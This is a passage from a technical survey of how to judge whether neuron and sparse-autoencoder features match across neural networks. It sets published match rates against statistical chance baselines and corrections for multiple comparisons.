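With enough text, almost every unit has a best match that differs significantly from zero. Over 100 million independent tokens, a best-match correlation of 0.001 has a p-value of around $10^{-18}$, even after correcting for a search through 98,304 candidates, yet one unit explains only a millionth of the other's variance. Two neurons that are both very slightly more active in long documents could easily reach that level. Corrections for multiple testing would not exclude such a match, because they limit false rejections of the null, and this correlation is real, though too small to matter.

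Small samples hide this problem because only high correlations are significant in them, as Yarkoni noted. In *Pixels to Voxels*, Agrawal, Stansbury and colleagues (2014) predicted brain activity from the features of computer vision models and tested the predictions on 126 images. A correlation had to exceed 0.33 to be significant at the 0.0001 level. With 100,000 voxels per person, about ten would pass by chance, but every voxel that passed had a measured correlation that explained at least 11% of the variance. With 100 million independent tokens, a correlation of 0.00037 would be significant at the same level.

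### Testing against a minimum similarity

A more useful null for a large sample is that the true similarity is at most some minimum $\rho_0$, such as 0.5. For roughly normal activations, Fisher's transformation gives a simple test:

$$z = \left(\operatorname{artanh} r - \operatorname{artanh}\rho_0\right)\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}-3}$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size, and $r$ should be measured on held-out text because selecting the best match inflates the correlation on the text used for the search. With 400 effective samples, a correlation of 0.52 gives $z = 0.54$ and a p-value of 0.29, which is weak evidence that the true correlation exceeds 0.5. With 10,000 effective samples, the same correlation gives a p-value of 0.003. A correlation of 0.60 clearly passes the test even with 400 effective samples.

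For sparse features, resampling whole documents is a safer way to compute p-values than Fisher's formula. A researcher can then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values, where a false discovery is a declared match whose true similarity is 0.5 or less.

With 100 million tokens, this test gives nearly the same answer as counting the units above 0.5, because sampling noise can change the result only for units very close to the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues' fixed cutoff therefore works as a test against a minimum excess, if their effective sample size is large. More elaborate statistics would help much more in a study with a few hundred documents.

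Researchers can't derive the minimum similarity for a match from statistics alone because, as Gröger and colleagues point out, representational similarity has no ground-truth scale. They can choose it by deciding which errors to exclude. For example, a feature that merges two perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so a minimum of 0.75 excludes these matches, while 0.7 allows them.

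The random-rotation baseline can also replace the fixed minimum. The researcher computes the p-value as before, but uses the best match to random mixtures instead of the best match to shuffled units. With 99 rotations, a neuron whose best correlation is higher than its best match to the mixtures every time has a p-value of 0.01. The p-value is the same whether the neuron's correlation is 0.90 and the mixtures reach about 0.20, or its correlation is 0.30 and the mixtures reach about 0.27, so the paper also has to report the correlation and the baseline.

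Reporting several thresholds shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of threshold. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, gives the share of one-to-one pairs with a cosine above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. *Unstable Features* varies the threshold over a wide range and finds that the share of stable features changes but the ranking of SAE designs doesn't. Li suggests also reporting how many pairs have matching effects on the model's output.

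### Matches in every network or in at least one

With several networks, a researcher also has to decide how many must contain a match. Suppose a unit has no counterpart in any of four other networks but has a 5% probability of a chance match in each. If the four results are independent, the unit will match in at least one network 18.5% of the time and in all four 0.0006% of the time.

The second figure, for the stricter rule, applies only to units with no counterpart in any network. If a unit has clear counterparts in three networks, one chance match in the fourth is enough for a false result, so its error rate is still 5%. The four results are also not independent, because every comparison uses the same unit of A and usually the same text. A unit whose activations are dominated by one extreme value may match by chance in several networks because of that value.

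P-values can be combined to fit the claim. Suppose a unit has p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.30 in four networks.

| Claim | Combined p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A match in at least one network | 4 × the smallest | 0.004 |
| A match in at least three | 2 × the third smallest | 0.04 |
| A match in all four | The largest | 0.30 |

These combinations are valid even if the results depend on each other. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can then take one combined p-value per unit.

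Requiring a match in every network also misses more real counterparts as the number of networks grows. A feature that reappears in 90% of training runs has a 66% chance of appearing in all of four other networks, and almost no chance of appearing in all of 95. Fewer features would therefore qualify as "stable" under Lim and colleagues' definition if they used more than two other seeds. *Unstable Features* avoids this problem by estimating each feature's probability of reappearing, with a standard error of at most about five percentage points.

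Under the looser rule, the share of features with at least one counterpart instead rises as seeds are added, from 42% with one other seed to about 65% with eight in the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose. If every feature had the same independent 42% probability of reappearing in each seed, only about 1% would lack a counterpart after eight. About 35% actually lack one, which shows that some features rarely reappear with any seed.

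A feature can have a match in every network even if the networks don't all share that feature. Peng and colleagues call a feature persistent if it has a match in every larger SAE they trained, and they find the matches separately for each SAE. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows angles of up to 45.6 degrees, so two matches on opposite sides of the original feature can be 91 degrees apart, with a cosine of about −0.02 between them. Comparing the matches with each other would reveal such cases and requires no further training.

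## Reported match rates for dictionary features, set against chance

At the same cosine threshold of 0.7, published match rates for dictionary features range from under 2% to over 70%. Several studies report no baseline, but for decoder directions readers can calculate one from the width of the activation space and the number of candidates. Each chance level calculated below is the cosine that, on average, one candidate in a random set of that size would exceed. These levels are lower bounds if the directions use the space unevenly or share a mean.

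### Two seeds on one language model

Paulo and Belrose published their match rates in January 2025 and kept them in the 2026 conference version. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of a block of neurons in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of the model's own training text. They counted a feature as shared if one-to-one matching by encoder and by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. On Pythia-160M, 42% of all features were shared. For SAEs of Llama 3 8B with 131,072 features, the share was 30%.

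The best random direction would have a cosine of about 0.144 in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M and 0.068 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B. Chance could produce cosines of 0.7 only if the features used the space extremely unevenly. To get a 42% match rate by chance, Pythia's 768 dimensions would have to behave like 27 equally used ones, and to get 30%, Llama's 4,096 would have to behave like 32.

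Requiring the two matchings to agree gives less protection against chance matches than it would if the encoder and decoder were unrelated. In that case, two random one-to-one matchings would agree on one feature on average, however large the dictionary. But each decoder starts as a copy of its encoder, so two features with similar decoder vectors by chance may well have similar encoder vectors too. The threshold excludes more chance matches than the agreement requirement does. Paulo and Belrose also found that allowing several features to have the same partner hardly changes the shared fraction.

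The features without a match provide a rough check on the calculated level. The average cosine is 0.72 for pairs on which the two matchings agree and 0.33 for those on which they disagree, which is still more than twice the random level of 0.144. Uneven use of the space could cause this, and so could features that partly overlap because the two SAEs divide the same content differently. If uneven use explained the whole difference, the space would behave like one with about 140 equally used dimensions, where the expected number of chance matches above 0.7 in the whole dictionary is still far below one. Only features that lie along the same dominant axis could exceed 0.7 without being real counterparts.

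A cosine above chance is weak evidence that two features respond to the same thing. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated place and institution names in legal citations. Its partner has a cosine of 0.44 with it, well above chance, but a language model described the partner as responding to punctuation marks. Another feature, for country names in US Supreme Court citations, has a partner at 0.10. The best of 32,768 random directions would usually have a higher cosine, so the pairing probably means nothing. These examples exaggerate the typical difference, because the researchers chose unmatched pairs in which the first feature had a good description and the second a poor one.

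### Dictionary size and training length

In Pythia-160M, the fraction of shared features fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active per token, and rose when they trained for longer. Chance can't explain the drop in larger dictionaries, because extra candidates make chance matches slightly more common.

Larger dictionaries can share a smaller percentage of their features but a greater number. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale, which is right for the percentages. But 42% of 32,768 is about 13,800 features, while 30% of 131,072 is about 39,300, so the larger dictionaries have almost three times as many features in common. They were also trained on a different model, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

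At similar sparsity, SAEs that use ReLU and an activity penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90% of features were shared between seeds.

Some high match rates may come from SAEs that were not trained independently. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Another group had used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the shared seed. As in the pruning study, a chance baseline would not reveal this problem.

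### A higher rate in a smaller dictionary

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applies nearly the same definition to TopK SAEs of Pythia-70M, using absolute cosines. Under 2% of features were shared. With a small penalty on the squared weights, the share rose to about 35%, and the average best cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. For 512-dimensional activations and dictionaries of 16,384 features, the calculated chance level for the best cosine is 0.18.

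Chance matches are negligible in both cases, but the two percentages have very different denominators. They count only "alive" features, meaning those whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1 with each other. With 40 active features per token, the SAE without the penalty had 16,384 alive features and the one with it had 1,699. The numbers of shared features are therefore roughly

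$$0.02 \times 16{,}384 \approx 330 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.35 \times 1{,}699 \approx 600$$

The first number is an upper limit, since the rate was below 2%. The penalty probably creates more shared features, but much of the increase in the percentage comes from removing about 90% of the dictionary. With the penalty, shared features make up only about 3.6% of all 16,384 features.

In the study's SAEs for handwritten digits, training with the penalty led to 12.5% of all features and 22.5% of alive features being shared, compared with 1.7% by either count without it.

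The researchers suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, which would fit the finding in Pythia-160M that smaller dictionaries agree more. Training an SAE without the penalty but with about 1,700 features would test this, but they leave that for future work. If that SAE also had a 35% match rate, the penalty would be a convenient way to choose the size, with no separate effect on reproducibility.

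The study also measures how similar features are within one dictionary, which helps to check whether the space is evenly used. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the average absolute cosine is $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.035 for $d = 512$. The measured average was 0.043 without the penalty and with 40 active features per token. Solving the formula for $d$ gives about 344 dimensions, which raises the chance level from 0.18 to 0.21. With 320 active features, the measured average was 0.035, the same as for random directions. At least in these SAEs, uneven use of the space makes little difference to the chance level. The calculation assumes that cosines are roughly normally distributed, so it could miss a small group of very similar features.

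### Larger dictionaries and different training text

Peng and colleagues report some of the highest match rates. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, Gemini (3,072 dimensions) and Nemotron (4,096 dimensions), which turn a whole text into a single vector. For each feature in a dictionary of 4,096, they looked for a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries, matching one-to-one within each. They found matches in all five for 72.6% of Gemini features and 69.4% of Nemotron features.

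The best of 131,072 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 for Gemini and 0.07 for Nemotron. Matching by activations instead, with a minimum correlation of 0.7, gives match rates of 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. Cosine and activation correlation lead to similar conclusions, although Gemini's match rate is noticeably lower by activations.

These results can be consistent with the decline in match rates that Paulo and Belrose found for larger dictionaries, because the two studies use different denominators. Peng and colleagues measure the share of a small dictionary's features that reappear in a large one, while Paulo and Belrose measure the share of a large dictionary's features that reappear in another of the same size. If every dictionary contains the most common features and a larger one adds many rare, unstable ones, the first rate will be high and the second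 will fall as dictionaries grow.

A theory by Peng and colleagues predicts something similar. They assume that a model's activations are sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that a good enough sparse dictionary recovers the most common of them. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the number of features that a dictionary of size $m$ is guaranteed to recover grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, making the dictionary four times as large doubles the number of guaranteed features but halves their share of the dictionary. This is a lower bound, and in their simulations SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

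They also compared SAEs with 16,384 features trained on five selections of text. Between 26% and 59% of features matched, again far above the calculated chance level of 0.06 to 0.07. Very few of these matches required choosing among close candidates, since the range was still 25% to 57% when they accepted only pairs in which neither feature had another partner above 0.7.

The five selections of training text partly overlap, however. One is the full collection, which contains the others. Two split the question-answering and search data into Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia text, and the last two split the same data at random. Of the ten possible pairs, only Wikipedia against non-Wikipedia and one random half against the other share no datasets. Those two pairs are the best test of whether features recur when the text changes.

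The baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. PCA directions from different selections of text usually matched at a rate of 0%, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that similar data can't be the only reason for the SAE matches. The comparison shows that SAE features are more reproducible than principal components, but PCA can have a low match rate even when the data are practically identical. If ten axes carry almost the same variance, small differences between two samples of text can rotate those axes arbitrarily. The best match for each would then typically have an absolute cosine of only about 0.6, so most of the ten would miss the threshold.

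PCA also gives fewer candidates (3,072 or 4,096 instead of 16,384). Random directions with the same covariance as the decoder directions would be a more informative baseline.

Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 feature pairs between the two embedding models with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 with at least 0.5. Each dictionary has 131,072 features, so the match rates are 8% and 21%. The correlations were computed over 89 million texts, so sampling noise is negligible except for extremely rare features. The comparison has no baseline for the similarity that any two dictionaries would show simply because their models represent the same texts. Some of the matched features are very specific, such as those for trigonometric half-angle identities or trade tariffs, so a shared preference for frequent words is unlikely to explain those matches.

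### A transformer and a Mamba model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues correlated the activations of dictionary features from one-layer transformers trained with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues extended the approach to two architectures, comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running state. Both models have 768-dimensional activations.

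They trained an SAE with 24,576 features at each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24 layers. For every Pythia feature, they took its highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer, measured across a million tokens. Each Pythia feature therefore had 589,824 candidates, and several could match the same Mamba feature. The highest correlations averaged 0.681. They exceeded 0.7 for more than 55% of Pythia features and 0.95 for more than a quarter.

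If the responses were unrelated and roughly normal, and the tokens independent, the best candidate would reach only about 0.005. Wang and colleagues used a much more demanding baseline, replacing the Mamba SAEs with random ones that had the same number of features and the same number active per token. Each random feature still responds to Mamba's real activations on the same text, so this baseline includes similarity that comes from a shared space and sparsity. It averaged just below 0.2 over 16 repetitions.

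They also measured how similar the features would be without a change of architecture:

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random SAEs on Mamba | just under 0.2 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| SAEs on Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on the same Pythia model, another SAE seed | 0.806 |

The last row is a realistic ceiling because its only source of variation is SAE training. On a scale from the random SAEs (0%) to this ceiling (100%), Mamba reaches about 80% and the other Pythia model about 87%. Most of Mamba's shortfall therefore also appears between two transformers. Mamba's 24 layers offer twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12, so its average may be slightly too high by comparison.

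The average correlation is clearly above chance. It is less certain how much of the 55% match rate is above chance, because a baseline average of 0.2 doesn't show how many of the baseline correlations exceed 0.7. In the most extreme case, 28% of features could have a best correlation of 0.7 with the random SAEs while the rest had a correlation of zero. Such a split is very unlikely, and even then the 55% match rate would be about twice the baseline's. Publishing the baseline's match rate at the 0.7 threshold would remove the uncertainty.

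Comparison with random SAEs doesn't test whether the matches depend on training the language models. Wang and colleagues report that features with correlations near 1 are typically very simple and respond only to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. SAEs trained on two untrained networks could well find such features too. This matters most for the quarter of features with correlations above 0.95. Most pairs that respond to more complex themes have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features for the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples of it. A threshold of 0.7 therefore keeps the single-token pairs but drops many of the thematic pairs, which are harder to explain without learning in the language models.

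Features with a best correlation below about 0.2 match a trained Mamba SAE no better than an average feature matches a random one. When GPT-4o rated how consistent each feature's strongest activations were, the same threshold roughly separated the inconsistent features from the consistent ones.

Matched features also tend to be at similar relative depths. Features in layer 5 of Pythia mostly match features around layer 10 of Mamba. Coincidences between unrelated features would not produce this pattern, but it could arise if the two models hold similar information at similar depths and divide it differently among features.

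Single neurons match much less well than SAE features. Their average best correlation was 0.291, against a random baseline of 0.078, and fewer than 15% of neurons exceeded 0.4. Subtracting the baselines leaves 0.21 for neurons and just under 0.49 for SAE features, so the advantage of SAE features doesn't come from their higher chance level.

### A mean cosine of 0.35 in small networks

Chance matters much more in *PhysSAE*, where both the networks and the similarities are small. The study trained networks to solve six physics equations, then fitted three SAEs, each with 512 features and a different seed, to the 128 neurons of each network's last hidden layer. It matched the SAEs' decoder directions one-to-one. The mean cosine was 0.353 overall and ranged from 0.331 to 0.371 across equations. Only 1.5% of features had a match above 0.7.

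The researchers take the low average to mean that different seeds find different but equally valid descriptions of the same network. They give no chance level for the matching, so it isn't clear whether 0.353 reflects weak agreement or none.

Among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, an average of one has a cosine above 0.25 with a given feature. The average cosine after one-to-one matching would be between about 0.24 and 0.27. If the SAEs use all 128 dimensions evenly, the reported average is clearly above chance.

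But if the decoder directions use only 64 dimensions, the calculated chance level is 0.353, the same as the reported average. Chance would explain the average for each of the six equations if the effective dimension were roughly 60 to 75, depending on the equation. That is plausible for networks whose activations vary smoothly over one space coordinate and time. The study rescales every neuron to the same variance before training the SAEs, but this doesn't remove correlations between neurons, so the effective dimension could still be far below 128.

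The average squared cosine between randomly paired features from two of the dictionaries would largely settle whether the features agree more than chance predicts. They do if that value is near $1/128 \approx 0.008$, but if it is near $1/64 \approx 0.016$, the reported average could arise without any real matches.

The dictionaries probably share a handful of features, or a few strongly used directions, however the average cosine is interpreted. About eight of the 512 features in each dictionary (1.5%) have a match above 0.7, while the expected number of such matches by chance is practically zero, even in 64 dimensions. Chance would produce 1.5% if the features used only about 25 dimensions equally, but the average cosine would then be about 0.55, well above the observed value.

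*PhysSAE* uses a permutation test elsewhere, when it searches 512 features for the one that correlates most with a physical quantity such as the steepness of the solution. The test shuffles the quantity's values across 4,000 points in space and time and repeats the search 500 times. Averaged over networks, the best correlations range from 0.675 to 0.943 and are more than ten standard deviations above the shuffled ones. But the physical quantities and the activations both vary smoothly, so shuffling the values freely makes the baseline too low. If the 4,000 points were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the best of 512 unrelated features would reach about 0.65 in absolute value. Comparing each feature with the same quantity shifted in space or time would be a fairer test.

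### The rates side by side

The table adds the neuron studies, whose published figures include or come with a baseline. An asterisk marks a cosine calculated from evenly spread random directions. "Holds" means that removing the expected chance matches would barely change the result. The matched units may still affect the model's output differently. Li found that only 12% to 70% of matched pairs in vision models affected it in the same way.

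| Comparison | Dimensions and candidates | Matching rule | Reported result | Level for unrelated units | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 768; 32,768 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 42% of all features | 0.144* | Holds |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 4,096; 131,072 | Same | 30% of all features | 0.068* | Holds |
| *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, no penalty | 512; 16,384 | Same, absolute cosine above 0.7 | Under 2% of alive features | 0.18* | Holds |
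| Same study, with penalty | 512; 1,699 alive | Same | About 35% of alive features | 0.15* | Shrinks to about 4% when divided by all features |
| Peng and colleagues, larger dictionaries | 3,072 or 4,096; up to 131,072 | One-to-one, decoder cosine at least 0.7 in all five | 73% and 69% of 4,096 features | 0.08* and 0.07* | Holds |
| Peng and colleagues, other text | 3,072 or 4,096; 16,384 | One-to-one, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 26% to 59% of features | 0.07* and 0.06* | Holds, but most pairs share some text |
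| Peng and colleagues, Gemini and Nemotron | 131,072 candidates | Activation correlation at least 0.7 | About 8% of features | No baseline for shared structure | Exceeds sampling noise; the rest cannot be judged |
| Wang and colleagues, SAE features | 589,824 candidates | Many-to-one, correlation above 0.7 | Over 55% of Pythia features | Average just under 0.2 with random SAEs | Mostly holds; the part due to training cannot be judged |
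| Wang and colleagues, neurons | All Mamba neurons | Many-to-one, best correlation | Average of 0.291 | Average of 0.078 | Shrinks to 0.21 |
| *PhysSAE*, average | 128; 512 | One-to-one, decoder cosine | Average of 0.353 | 0.24 to 0.27*, or about 0.35* in 64 dimensions | Cannot be judged |
| *PhysSAE*, close matches | 128; 512 | One-to-one, decoder cosine above 0.7 | 1.5% of features | 0.25* | Holds |
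| Gurnee and colleagues, GPT2-medium neurons | 98,304 candidates | Excess correlation above 0.5, averaged over four models | 1.27% of neurons | Already subtracted | Holds |
| Nandan and colleagues, GPT-2 Small neurons | 36,864 candidates | Excess correlation above 0.5, for each pair of models | 5.71% of neurons | Already subtracted | Holds |
| Dravid and colleagues, Rosetta Neurons | 40,000 to 2 million neurons | Mutual nearest neighbours, no threshold | Count grows as a power of 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 to 100 pairs after shuffling tokens | Growth holds; individual pairs cannot be judged |
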